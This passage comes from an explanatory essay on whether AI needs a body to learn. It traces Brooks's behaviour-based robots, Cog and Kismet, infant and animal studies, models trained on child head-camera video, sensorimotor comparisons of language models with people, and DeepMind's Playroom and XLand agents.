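Here **h** is the pull towards the goal, *d*<sub>i</sub> is the distance to the *i*th echo, **u**<sub>i</sub> is an arrow of length one pointing away from it, and *k* sets the strength of the push. Halving the distance makes the push four times as strong, so the robot swerves harder as it gets closer.

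None of this needs a central map. The sonars give a rough picture of the distances around the robot, but new readings keep replacing it. The exploring layer tracks only its goal and how far the robot has moved. If someone moves the chair, the robot has no stored position for the chair that needs correcting.

The design could get the robot out of some traps. A sonar error sometimes made it choose a goal on the far side of a wall. It would drive up to the wall and stop where the pull of the goal and the push of the wall nearly cancelled. After a few seconds, another program would detect that the robot was idle and start a search for a new goal, without any part of the controller having to work out that a wall was in the way.

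The real robot was about 30 inches tall and did most of its computing on a separate machine. It ran for several hours in a laboratory and a computer room without hitting anything, though Brooks admitted that the moving obstacles had been kept slow. Two people could herd it through a doorway. The paper listed eight levels of competence, but the robot had reached only two and part of a third. The remaining levels included building maps, reasoning about particular objects and making plans to change the world. Brooks called map making crucially important, so he was objecting to making everything depend on one central model, not to maps themselves.

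### Kirsh's objection

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh thought the higher levels would need something different in kind. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (Kirsh, 1991), he took Brooks to be claiming that perhaps 97% of human activity needs no concepts. For Kirsh, having a concept means being able to pick out what different situations have in common and combine that common feature freely with other ideas. Someone with the concept *red* can imagine that an apple is red, or a tin of paint, or a door that is currently green.

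Kirsh conceded that perception can guide a surprising amount of behaviour. In a jigsaw puzzle, for example, the player can look for the right corner or edge without planning ahead, because each piece either fits or doesn't, and placing one correctly never causes trouble later. Perception is not enough when people can't perceive the information they need for the next move. Kirsh listed five kinds of activity like this: predicting what other people will do, preparing for events beyond the reach of the senses, taking a view other than one's own (as in following a recipe), solving problems such as how much paper a parcel needs, and creative activities such as much of language.

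Making tea combines several of these. Simple controllers might handle the pouring and stirring, but someone has to work out how many cups the guests need. Whoever loads the tray must also allow for the cups still to come and the walk to the parlour.

Kirsh's point about learning turned out to matter more for Cog. A robot might find drink cans by looking for a red streak and a shiny curved surface, but those cues are useless for finding a coffee cup. The engineers can add another layer for cups, and for each new object after that. But then the engineers, rather than the robot, have worked out what cans and cups have in common, and the robot has learned nothing that will help it find a vase.

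*Intelligence without Representation*, a 2020 history with the same title as Brooks's paper, quotes his complaint that critics often took the paper to advocate "absolutely no representation". Brooks rejected that reading in *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991) because individual layers could keep partial models of whatever was relevant to them. This is a fair defence, but it doesn't answer Kirsh, who had already granted that signals inside Brooks's robots might count as representations and was asking where concepts would come from.

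Cog was the fuller answer, and Brooks seems to have had Kirsh in mind when he titled a 1997 paper on the subject *From Earwigs to Humans*. *Building Brains for Bodies* (Brooks and Stein, 1993), the project's founding proposal, suggested how concepts might grow out of behaviour. The robot would first learn to respond in the same way to many similar situations, so that an observer could say, for instance, that it had put the red blocks together. The same internal processes would later run without sensory input, as a kind of imagination. Language would then let the robot describe its own behaviour to itself. Designers would not need to program in symbols at the start. Brooks and Stein didn't deny that a mature mind has something like concepts, and they disagreed with Kirsh mainly about whether designers had to supply them.

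Oren Etzioni accepted the goal of studying complete agents in real environments but saw no need for robots. *Intelligence without Robots*, Etzioni's reply to Brooks, proposed using operating systems and databases as the environments instead, partly because experiments there would be cheaper and need less specialised skill.

### From insects to an infant

By 1993, Brooks and Stein had helped design and build more than 100 robots. One six-legged machine ran over 1,500 small processes on a single processor. The robots still had roughly the abilities of insects, and the group now proposed to skip the stages between insect and human.

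Brooks and Stein justified the jump mainly by the arrival of cheap parallel computers. They thought there was, for the first time, "plausibly enough computation available". They admitted that they would make only a small start, and expected to gain more from the attempt than from the finished robot.

Cog's designers had several reasons for giving the robot a human-like body. One came from the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson, who argued that people build abstract thought out of bodily experience. Phrases such as "confronting" a fact or "basing" an argument on something borrow from physical actions. If human thought works this way, a robot needs similar experiences to think as humans do. The proposal therefore called for strain gauges on the spine, so the robot could sense when it was leaning, and heat sensors on the motors, so it could sense how hard it had been working.

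Another reason to build a human-shaped robot was that people could teach it. They already know how to hand things to such a robot, get its attention and show it what to do, so it could learn from them much as an infant learns from a parent. Brooks, Breazeal and colleagues added in *Technologies for Human/Humanoid Natural Interactions* that it would fit into a world of objects people had designed for themselves. The group also preferred real bodies to simulated ones because gravity and friction are already present in the real world, while a simulator has to calculate them.

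The first version of Cog was an immobile torso with no arms or hearing. Each eye had two black-and-white cameras, one with a wide view and one for detail. Cog ran on a network of 16-megahertz processors, each with a megabyte of working memory, and the group could expand the network to 256 processors. By the time of *The cog project* (1999), Cog had a torso, arms, neck and head, but no legs. It had 21 degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move, and senses of sight, hearing, balance, touch and limb position.

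The proposal's timetable ran to September 1997. It started with eye movements and progressed through reaching, grasping, face recognition and taking turns in "conversation". The most advanced entries were a simple early language, symbols, mental rehearsal and imagination. In *The practical requirements for making a conscious robot*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a member of the team, listed speech among Cog's future talents, along with using its eyes to guide how it handled objects and protecting itself from harm.

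### What Cog and Kismet learned

*Alternative Essences of Intelligence* (Brooks, Breazeal and colleagues, 1998) describes what Cog could do five years into the project. Its best results came from using one ability to train another. Cog first learned which eye movement would centre a given point in its view. Reusing what it had learned made it much easier to learn to point at things with its arm. Cog also used sight to train its hearing. Things that make a noise often move, so when Cog saw movement and heard a sound at the same time, it used the visible position to learn where such sounds came from.

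Cog's arms could do some rhythmic tasks without a plan. Each joint had its own oscillator, a small program that produces a rhythm and adjusts it to the forces measured at that joint. The oscillators were not connected to each other. When Cog held a Slinky, a loose spring toy, with one end in each hand, the spring's pull brought the arms into step. Without the Slinky, they moved independently. The same method let Cog turn a crank without a model of the arm or the crank.

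Cog could also find faces and eyes and copy a person's nod or shake of the head. Towards the end of the project, Paul Fitzpatrick and Giorgio Metta had it poke objects on a table. An object is hard to separate from its background in a still image, but when Cog pushed one, the parts that moved together showed where the object began and ended. After many pokes, Cog could predict which way some familiar objects would roll. These experiments are perhaps the best evidence from Cog that a machine can learn things by acting that it can't easily learn by watching.

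Kismet, a robot related to Cog, was a head with movable ears, eyebrows and lips. Cynthia Breazeal built it in the late 1990s to study how a robot might learn from a caregiver. She programmed it with needs for company and stimulation, and its expression changed with how well people met them. If someone waved a toy too close to its face, Kismet looked annoyed or turned away, and people usually backed off. It could tell praise from scolding by tone of voice, and it babbled in reply.

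But Kismet didn't understand the words, and Breazeal had programmed most of its emotional behaviour in advance. The expressions were supposed to help people adjust their teaching to the robot's level. They were good at getting people to behave like caregivers, but Kismet had no way to learn most of what a caregiver teaches a child.

Cog never acquired a language or reached the timetable's goals of symbols and imagination. It could not make tea or do any of the other things on Kirsh's list in a general way. Its skills were largely separate student projects, so they did not combine into one system that kept growing. The way the group tested these skills also limits what they can show about general intelligence. Learning to move its eyes helped Cog learn to point, which is real transfer, but both skills use the body. Nobody tested whether pointing, poking or playing with a Slinky made Cog better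 at anything that didn't involve its body.

### Why progress stopped

Work on Cog ended around 2003, and the robot went to the MIT Museum. In a 2001 essay in *Nature*, *The relationship between matter and life*, Brooks had asked why robots and simulated creatures still fell so far short of living things. He suggested that researchers might have a few settings wrong, that their models might be too simple, or that they might need more computing power, but he leaned towards the possibility that the models lacked something fundamental that nobody had yet imagined.

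Cog certainly lacked computing power. If each of its processors was roughly an average computer of 1991, Moravec's estimate of a millionfold shortfall in perception and movement implies that all 256 together were still about 4,000 times too weak. This figure is very rough, but Brooks and Stein's optimism about computing would be justified only if it were wrong by a huge factor. Still, a faster computer would have helped only with things the group knew how to program. It could have given Cog sharper vision, but there was no working program for imagination or language.

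A better explanation is that the project lacked a learning method that scaled. For each skill, the researchers had to find a suitable source of feedback and connect it to the right part of the robot. Sight could correct hearing, but no equally simple signal could teach Cog what a promise is, or what a can and a cup have in common. Brooks and colleagues came close to saying this in 1998, when they listed among their open problems what kind of learning would let such a system keep developing, and how it could use old skills in new situations. The second is Kirsh's problem of the can and the cup.

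The group considered neural networks, the method that eventually scaled, but set them aside. In 1993, Brooks and Stein wrote that the gap between neuroscience and computation was still too large for a neural-network approach to a project of this size. This was reasonable at the time, because nobody had the data or the computers to train very large networks. From about 2012, larger networks, more data and faster chips produced rapid progress in vision and later in language. This progress counts somewhat against Brooks's idea of a missing principle, because the basic training methods were already known in the 1980s. It also suggests that the lack of computing power and the lack of a learning method were partly the same problem.

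Cog's failure is weak evidence that the premise was false as well. The group's theory was that concepts would emerge from a rich set of bodily skills, and Cog never had a rich enough set to test it. No one would expect a child with Cog's abilities to talk either. Language models are a more serious problem for the theory, because they can adapt a recipe or take advice without ever having learned to reach for anything. Even if they got this ability from people with bodies, they learned language without bodies of their own. Brooks's guess that reason would be fairly simple once a machine could perceive and move also looks wrong as a guide to research, because AI advanced much faster in language and mathematics than in household robotics.

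### What survived in commercial robots

Brooks's ideas did better in products with modest aims. He had founded iRobot with Colin Angle and Helen Greiner in 1990, and in 2002 the company launched the Roomba vacuum cleaner. Early Roombas had no map of the house. They switched between simple behaviours such as spiralling, following walls and turning away after a bump, and covered most of the floor if they ran for long enough. In 2015, iRobot introduced a model that used a camera to build a map, so that it could clean in neat rows and, after recharging, resume where it had stopped.

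Stanley, the driverless car that won a 2005 desert race run by the US defence research agency DARPA, also combined the subsumption architecture with deliberate planning, according to lecture slides by Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2016). The slides describe about 30 independent modules in six layers.

Cog's springy arms were designed to give way when they bumped into someone. Brooks's next company, Rethink Robotics, used the same kind of joint in Baxter, a factory robot that went on sale in 2012. Workers could teach Baxter a task by moving its arm by hand, and a pair of eyes on a screen showed where it was about to reach. Rethink closed in 2018 after disappointing sales. Brooks has remained sceptical of more ambitious humanoids, and in 2025 he criticised the way companies were training them.

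## What a child's senses teach, and what text already contains

Cog's designers modeled the robot on an infant because they believed a child's mind develops from what its body does. Experiments on young animals and studies of children test that belief more directly than a robot can. Researchers have also trained neural networks on video from a camera worn on a toddler's head. Language models are relevant too, because they learn from text, and people have written down much of what they learned through their bodies.

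### The kitten carousel

Richard Held and Alan Hein's 1963 carousel experiment is the classic evidence that an animal must act to learn to see. They raised pairs of kittens in the dark except for three hours a day in a lighted carousel, where one kitten walked and pulled the other along. They then tested the kittens on a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass with a surface just beneath it on one side and an apparent drop on the other. The kittens that had walked avoided the drop, while those that had ridden showed no sign of noticing it.

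To test whether riding had just made the kittens sluggish, Hein and colleagues later had individual kittens use one eye while walking and the other while riding. A kitten then avoided the cliff when it could use the "walking" eye but failed when it had to rely on the other, so sluggishness can't be the explanation. The result also shows how narrow the learning was, because walking taught the kitten to guide itself with one eye and the skill didn't transfer to the other.

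Other researchers had trouble repeating the original result. In 1988, Walk and colleagues suspected that the carried kittens had paid less attention to their surroundings. They let some kittens watch toy cars race on a track, and these kittens learned to tell the deep side from the shallow one even though they couldn't walk around. Held's work on people had a similar history. Volunteers wearing prisms that shifted their view sideways adapted if they walked, but not if they sat in a wheelchair, even one they controlled themselves. Several other laboratories then found adaptation without active movement. By the late 1970s, the usual view was that active movement helps but isn't essential. This fits better with the claim that a body is a good route to learning than with the claim that a body is necessary.

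### Smith and Gasser's lessons from infants

In *The Development of Embodied Cognition* (2005), the psychologist Linda Smith and the computer scientist Michael Gasser drew six lessons from babies for people who build intelligent machines: use several senses, develop gradually, be physical, explore, be social and learn a language.

The first lesson depends on overlap between the senses. A baby who shakes a rattle sees, hears and feels it at once, and so can use each sense to train the others without an adult's help. Cog learned to locate sounds this way. Development is gradual partly because each new skill changes what the baby experiences next, as when crawling brings new rooms into view. Because babies have bodies, they can leave information in the world and look again when they need it, much as Brooks proposed for robots. They also explore without a fixed task, and often find something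 worth doing by moving aimlessly. Adults direct babies' attention and give them words, and Smith and Gasser thought language changes how children learn everything else.

One of their examples comes close to a controlled test. Babies of about nine months often can't get a toy out of a transparent box, because they reach straight for it and hit the side. They have less trouble with an opaque box. Smith and two colleagues had parents leave either transparent or opaque containers among their babies' toys for a month. Afterwards, the babies who had played with transparent containers quickly found the opening in the transparent box, and the others still failed.

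Handling the containers evidently taught the babies something that a month of ordinary visual experience had not. But like the kittens, they improved at a task very close to what they had practised. The experiment doesn't show whether a month with clear plastic boxes would help a child with counting or conversation. Smith and Gasser also described how infants typically develop, and there may be other ways to develop.

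### Growing up without sight or with little movement

Children who are blind from birth can still learn what words like "look" and "see" mean. *Language and Experience* (1985), by Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman, describes a blind girl who used both words sensibly from an early age. Asked to look up, she raised her hands, whereas sighted children wearing blindfolds turned up their faces. When an adult told her to touch something but not look at it, she tapped it without exploring it. She had connected "look" to her own way of perceiving things, which was by touch.

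Blind people also learn a surprising amount about colour. Kim and colleagues reported in 2021 that blind and sighted adults reasoned about it in much the same way. Both groups expected two fruits of the same kind to share a colour more often than two cars would, even though blind participants sometimes didn't know the fruit's usual colour. The blind participants understood what colour depends on, and they must have got most of that understanding from language.

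Severe motor impairment is harder to interpret, because a brain injury that affects movement can also affect thinking directly. Spinal muscular atrophy is more informative because it mainly weakens the muscles, and some children with the disease never walk. In a 2002 study, von Gontard and colleagues found that children and adolescents with the disease had normal intelligence, and the adolescents did rather well on verbal tests. The Irish writer Christopher Nolan had cerebral palsy and could control little more than his head and eyes. He typed with a stick attached to his forehead while his mother steadied his head, and published a book of poems at 15.

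These cases are strong evidence against the claim that general intelligence requires sight, walking or skilled hands. They don't show that a mind could develop with no body at all. The blind girl Landau and Gleitman studied explored with her hands, and Nolan could see, hear and feel. Everyone in these cases also had a brain that evolved to control a body, and a neural network starts without that evolved structure.

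### One child's view of the world

A neural network can receive what a child sees and hears without controlling where the child goes, rather like the carried kitten. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained one on recordings from a camera that a child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The 61 hours of video they used covered about 1% of the child's waking life over that period and yielded 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, mostly ordinary remarks by adults.

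Their model, CVCL, has one network for images and another for words. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, and training makes the two lists similar when a frame and an utterance occurred together and dissimilar when they didn't. This is contrastive learning. In its standard form, the penalty for frame *i* is

penalty = −log [ exp(*s*<sub>ii</sub> / τ) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*s*<sub>ij</sub> / τ) ]

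Here *s*<sub>ij</sub> is the similarity between frame *i* and utterance *j*, on a scale from −1 to 1, and τ controls how sharply the penalty distinguishes matching pairs from mismatched ones. The sum covers every utterance in the batch. Training also applies the same penalty from utterances to frames.

Suppose a frame shows a ball, and the batch contains "throw me the ball", "bath time" and "where's the cat?" Their similarities to the frame are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, and τ is 0.5. Dividing each similarity by τ and exponentiating gives about 4.95, 1.82 and 1.22, so the correct utterance's share is 4.95 / 7.99, or 62%, and the penalty is 0.48. If training changes the similarities to 0.9, 0.1 and 0, the share rises to 73% and the penalty falls to 0.31. The training data doesn't label which word matters or where the ball is, but over many frames, "ball" is the word that appears most reliably when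 a ball is visible.

To test the model, Vong and colleagues gave it a word and four pictures to choose from, so guessing would score 25%. One test used frames from the child's own recordings and covered 22 words. The other used 64 kinds of object photographed on a white background.

| Model | Child's own video | Objects on white |
|---|---|---|
| CVCL | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| CVCL, with frames and utterances shuffled | 26.7% | 25.6% |
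| CVCL, with an untrained image network | 38.0% | 23.4% |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million web images with text | 66.7% | 99.4% |
| Classifier trained on thousands of labelled frames | 81.6% | 90.7% |

Shuffling which words went with which video frames destroyed the learning, so the model needed words to come at roughly the right moment. CVCL almost matched CLIP on the child's own video with a tiny fraction of the training data, but it was far behind on images of objects against white backgrounds. It had learned what balls and chairs looked like in this child's life, and only some of that knowledge applied elsewhere.

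The model mistakenly associated "hand" with sand because adults mostly mentioned the child's hand while the child was playing in sand. A child who can feel and move a hand would probably not make this mistake. The model also had difficulty with "toy" because toys look so different from one another. It learned from separate still frames, which probably makes verbs hard to learn, and from transcripts that had already divided the speech into words.

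CVCL shows that a system can ground some words without acting. But the child's movements and interests determined what the camera recorded, and Vong and colleagues acknowledge that the child's actions and attention implicitly supported the model's success. A system can apparently learn at least the names of common objects from data collected by someone else's body.

### Larger sets of infant video

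*On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) extended this work to three children. It used automatic transcription to obtain about seven times as much data and found that models could learn words from each child's recordings. *Objects Before Words* (Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues, 2026) addressed a different problem, that the thing an adult names is often missing from the frame or lost among other things. Its method biases the network towards treating the scene as separate objects, and it beat CVCL by 2.6 percentage points on a 15-word version of the test.

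Developers can also clean up the data in ways a child can't. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) kept only 138 of 478 hours for training, partly by using an existing AI model to discard clips in which the speech and video seemed unrelated.

In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained models on 863 hours of video from infants' cameras, 14 times as much as CVCL had. On tests of words and grammar where guessing scores 50%, a contrastive model averaged only 53.6% and a model that generates captions only 50.5%. The same designs reached 66.5% and 61.9% when trained on a similar amount of captioned pictures.

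Differences between the tests may explain why this result seems inconsistent with CVCL's success. Vong and colleagues got their better result on familiar scenes and 22 common words. Lin and colleagues also tested rarer words and grammar, and included cartoon pictures. CVCL itself scored a modest 34.7% on unfamiliar pictures.

Lin and colleagues blame the weak connection between what infants see and what they hear. An adult may be talking about lunch while the baby is looking at a shoe. To test this explanation, they deliberately mismatched some of the pictures and captions. The contrastive model's score dropped from 66.5% to 64.6% with half the captions shuffled, to 61.2% with three quarters shuffled, and to chance with all of them shuffled. The score fell only slightly even when most captions were wrong, but in infant video, sights and speech are matched almost as poorly as in the fully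 shuffled set.

They also tested for transfer, which is more relevant to general intelligence. If seeing the world deepens a system's grasp of language, a language network should do better on text-only tests after training with video. After training with the infant recordings, one network's score instead fell from 72.4% to 71.4% and the other's from 58.8% to 54.6%. Even the well-matched pictures gave essentially no benefit. The experiments used small networks and particular training methods, so they don't rule out transfer in larger systems.

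Infants do learn from this kind of experience, so the models are missing something. Lin and colleagues suggest several candidates, including following a speaker's gaze, remembering things mentioned a moment ago, and connecting words to actions and their effects. Only the last directly involves acting on the world, and they haven't yet shown which would help most.

### The octopus and the orange

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on text can't learn what the text means. They imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus that has never seen the islands taps the cable and becomes good at predicting how one islander replies to the other. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers in that islander's place.

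The octopus handles small talk well. When the remaining islander describes a new coconut catapult, it can reply that this sounds like a great idea, because similar replies have followed similar messages. Then a bear attacks, and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, so it can't work out a useful answer, and the deception fails. Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns things outside language. They thought the octopus couldn't learn that relation from the words alone.

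Current language models can give sensible advice about fending off a bear with pointed sticks. Their training text describes many encounters with bears, while the octopus had read only two people's messages, so the story is a poor guide to what text-trained systems can do. Bender and Koller could reply that useful answers aren't the same as understanding, but then the bear example no longer works as a test, and only the philosophical dispute about grounding remains. Their argument also covered only systems that learn from the form of language, so it doesn't directly apply to a model trained on images or on the results of running its own programs.

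In *Experience Grounds Language*, also from 2020, Yonatan Bisk and colleagues focused more on what each new source of experience would add. They described five stages: small collections of text, the text of the internet, perception, action and social life. One of their examples is whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana. A system that has read the internet may know that oranges and baseballs both roll. Pictures and video add each object's texture and how easily it squashes. Handling the objects shows how much force they can take, and that an orange is like a baseball to hold but like a banana to peel.

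Bisk and colleagues thought that understanding language requires this kind of embodied experience, though Ma and Narayanan point out that Bisk's group would accept a virtual body. A system trained on a lot of text can now fully answer the question about the orange, including the peel. The better question is whether text leaves out enough to affect harder problems.

### Comparing models' concepts with people's

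Psychologists have large surveys of how people experience the things words refer to, and researchers can give models the same questions. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, using about 4,400 words and testing GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. Seven of the questions, such as how exciting a flower is, had no direct link to a particular sense or body part. Six were about how strongly people experience something through a given sense, including sensations inside the body, and five were about actions with parts of the body, such as the hands or torso.

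Xu and colleagues tested whether each model agreed with people as closely as one person agrees with another. GPT-4 met that standard on all seven general questions, four of the six about senses and two of the five about movement. The other three models met it on some of the general questions and on none about senses or movement. Overall, the models did no worse on words for concrete things than on abstract words, so the gap came from the kind of question.

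GPT-4 and Gemini had trained on images, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM had trained only on text. The models with image training agreed with people more, especially on questions related to sight. How closely a question was related to sight explained about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5, and 26% for Gemini's gains over PaLM. The gains extended to touch, which people's ratings link to sight. But the newer models differed from the older ones in other ways, and GPT-3.5 already agreed closely with people about whether words were pleasant, which left little room for improvement there. Image training probably helped, but this comparison doesn't show how much.

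Newer models have closed much of the sensory gap. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models with a different survey of 751 nouns, so it is not an exact replication. On questions about the senses, Claude Opus 4.6's ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with people's, where 1 would be perfect agreement. On movement, its correlation was only 0.39, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was only 0.12. Larger models in the same family were usually much better on the senses but not consistently better on movement. The survey had only one question about movement, so this is weak evidence, but it is consistent with Xu and colleagues' result.

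Text may contain little about movement because people rarely describe details such as what their torso does when they pick up a suitcase. If so, more detailed descriptions or video might fill the gap. Xu and colleagues also suggest that knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body, and their data can't distinguish between the two explanations. Taste and smell are also hard to put into words. *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026) reports that language approximates people's ratings more closely for sight than for taste or smell.

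Chlapanis and colleagues found a larger difference when they stopped asking direct questions. They used the same method to categorize the properties that people and models freely listed for abstract words such as "justice". The best model's correlation with people was about 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. Models listed more word associations and fewer emotions than people did, and bigger models were no closer to people. Models can apparently describe how people experience these ideas, but do so only when asked. The experiment doesn't show that this difference makes them worse at anything.

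Even the ratings are easy to change. In *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini further training on people's ratings of English words. Its agreement with people about which words are alike in bodily experience rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised the English score to 0.58, and training only on ratings of the senses also improved its ratings of movement. But a version trained on questions and answers hardly improved, so some of the gain may have come from learning how to fill in a rating scale.

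A model can therefore come much closer to people's sensory ratings without a body. These surveys measure how much a model resembles a typical person, and a blind person would presumably answer some of the visual questions differently without being less intelligent. Low scores show what text leaves out, but they can't show that general intelligence depends on it.

### How much data comes through the eyes

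Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern neural networks, argues that text is too narrow a channel for learning how the world works. His best-known support for this is a comparison of quantities, which Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, sets out:

- A large language model reads about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens. At 2 bytes each, that is 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> bytes.
- A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. Two optic nerves with a million fibres each, carrying 10 bytes per fibre per second, would deliver about 10<sup>15</sup> bytes.

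By LeCun's earlier estimate, the child has taken in about 50 times as much data as the model. His more recent version, reported in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, puts both totals at about 10<sup>14</sup> bytes. The new figure for the child corresponds to about 1 byte per fibre per second instead of 10. Other estimates put the optic nerves' total at 1 to 10 megabits per second, which would give between 7 × 10<sup>12</sup> and 7 × 10<sup>13</sup> bytes over four years. The child's total can vary by a factor of more than 100, depending on the data rate used for the optic nerves, which is uncertain.

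A bigger problem is that bytes don't measure how much there is to learn. A participant in the forum discussion *Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on* remarks that seeing the same bedroom wall yet again teaches a person almost nothing. Most of what a child sees is just as repetitive, because each moment closely resembles the one before. LeCun answers that self-supervised systems need this redundancy because they learn by predicting parts of their own input, and they could predict nothing if every frame were unrelated to the last. This is a good reason to think that video is worth learning from, but bytes still don't measure how much it teaches, since a thousand more hours of the same wall would add very little to the first hour.

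Blind children are an even more serious problem for the comparison. They receive almost none of these bytes, and hearing and touch use far fewer nerve fibres than sight. Yet they are not far behind sighted children in language and reasoning, as they would be if the volume of visual data explained why children understand so much.

Still, children learn from remarkably little language. Frank (2023) estimates that a child who hears relatively little speech may have encountered only about 6 million words by age five. LeCun's 10<sup>13</sup> tokens are about 7.5 trillion words, over a million times as many. Frank points out that even a child who has heard much less language than others can learn the rules of a new board game, while models trained on as much text as a human encounters produced at best incoherent autocomplete. In the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *AI, embodiment and neuroscience*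 (2026), the neuroscientist Matthew Whiteway suggests that putting neural networks in robots could help them understand and generalise. Evolution may also have given children a better starting point, and adults adapt to what children already know. Since Lin and colleagues' networks gained so little from hundreds of hours of infant video, much of children's advantage probably lies in how they learn, and recording more of what they see won't supply that.

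## Agents that learn in simulated and predicted worlds

An agent with a simulated body can choose where to look and can lift a box to see what is under it, which a network that learns from recorded video can't do. It can also fall without damaging any hardware, and its developers can run thousands of copies at once. Many researchers therefore hope that simulation offers the benefits of a body without the cost of robots.

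Ben Goertzel was an early advocate of teaching AI systems in virtual worlds. *Nine Years to a Positive Singularity* (2008), published by the think tank IEET, describes his suggestion that these worlds could serve as incubators for young AI systems and spare developers the constant trouble of physical sensors and motors. In *AGI Preschool*, Bugaj and Goertzel (2009) proposed virtual environments modelled loosely on preschools, where early systems could learn and take tests as they developed somewhat like children. This was close to the plan for Cog, but with a simulated child instead of a physical robot. In *A General Intelligence Oriented Architecture for Embodied Natural Language Processing*, Goertzel, Pennachin and colleagues describe an agent that could answer simple English questions about the virtual world around it, though this is far short of general intelligence. The company DeepMind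 later tried a similar idea with large neural networks and far more data.

### Language games in a playroom

DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group built a simulated "Playroom", a set of rooms with toys and furniture that changed from one game to the next. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) describes how pairs of people played there. One player, the setter, received a prompt such as "Ask the other player to lift something", looked around and typed an instruction. The other, the solver, tried to carry it out. The group recorded 610,608 of these games, which it counts as about two years of human interaction.

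The agent that learned from the recordings received a 96-by-72-pixel image of the room and the other player's messages. Fifteen times a second, it chose where to look, whether to move and whether to grab something. It could also speak, using a vocabulary of about 550 words.

The group could have let the agent try things at random while people rewarded its successes, but this would have been hopelessly slow. If an untrained agent succeeds once in a thousand attempts, someone has to watch about a thousand attempts before giving any useful feedback. The agent therefore began by imitating the human players. The penalty is the same −log *p* that trains a language model, except that *p* is now the probability the agent gave to the action the person took:

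penalty = −Σ<sub>t</sub> log π(*a*<sub>t</sub> | *o*<sub>1</sub>, …, *o*<sub>t</sub>)

Here π is the policy, *a*<sub>t</sub> is the person's action at time *t*, and the *o*'s are everything the player had observed so far.

An agent trained only by imitation may, after a mistake, face a corner that no human player ever faced, and it has no example of how to recover. The group therefore trained another network to estimate the probability *D* that a stretch of play came from a person. The agent then practised in the room and received a reward of −log(1 − *D*), which is 2.3 for play judged 90% likely to be human and 0.1 for play judged 10% likely. This taught the agent to get back to situations that competent players reach.

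Human judges who watched the agents rated 20% of their attempts successful after training by imitation alone, and 57% after the full training, which also included exercises in matching words to pictures. In live games with people, the best agent succeeded 59% of the time, compared with more than 90% for pairs of people.

In the most interesting test, the group removed all games with an orange duck in the room, about 23,000, from the training data but kept other orange objects and ducks of other colours. When asked to lift an orange duck, the agent trained on the remaining games did almost as well as one trained on all of them. This is a small example of the ability to pick out a feature such as a colour and combine it freely with other ideas, which Kirsh thought Brooks's robots would lack.

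Skills also transferred from one kind of instruction to another. When trained on an eighth of the examples of placing objects, an agent that had also learned the other instructions reached 60% of full performance on a placing test, compared with 7% for an agent trained only on those placing examples. However, the rooms and controls were the same throughout, so these results show transfer only between tasks within the Playroom.

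### Millions of games without human players

The Playroom needed people to invent and play the games. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) replaced them with a program. Its environment, XLand, generates landscapes containing cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours, then sets goals for up to three players. An agent receives a view from its own position, a signal showing whether it is holding something, and its goal. It can move, carry objects and use a gadget that either freezes an object or briefly removes an object or player.

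Each goal combines simple relations such as *near*, *on*, *seeing* and *holding*. At every step the reward is

*r* = max<sub>i</sub> min<sub>j</sub> φ<sub>ij</sub>

where φ<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if relation *j* in option *i* is true and 0 otherwise. The minimum means that every relation in an option must hold, and the maximum means that one satisfied option is enough. Suppose the goal is "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one, or see your opponent". An agent that holds the purple sphere far from the yellow one gets min(1, 0) = 0 for that option. If it can see its opponent, the other option gives 1, and so the reward is 1.

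The rules allow more than 10<sup>37</sup> two-player games. The training program kept choosing games that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current agents. According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the last generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million different tasks. A game lasts 900 steps, or two minutes at normal speed, so 200 billion steps is roughly 850 years of continuous play.

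The main test set had 11,746 tasks that the researchers kept out of training, and they designed another 42 by hand, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. DeepMind reported that the agents satisfied their goal for at least one step in 94% of games and had a median normalised score of 110%. A normalised score of 100% means matching the best mixture of agents that the researchers had already trained, so the score does not measure how the agents compare with people.

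The agents' behaviour is better evidence of generality. In an unfamiliar game, they often moved objects around until they met the goal, then stopped. They sometimes built ramps to reach high places. They could also reuse what they had learned by trial and error. About 30 minutes of extra training brought large improvements on new tasks, while agents trained from scratch often failed to learn the same tasks at all.

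But all those tasks were about the positions of players and coloured shapes. The agents also always received their goal, whereas players of the later ARC-AGI-3 games have to work out theirs. Eight centuries of practice made the agents good at XLand, but the experiment didn't test whether they were good at anything else.

### SIMA 2 and generated worlds

For *SIMA 2* (2025), the SIMA Team at Google DeepMind started with a language model, Gemini Flash-Lite, and taught it to play games, instead of hoping that general ability would emerge from play.

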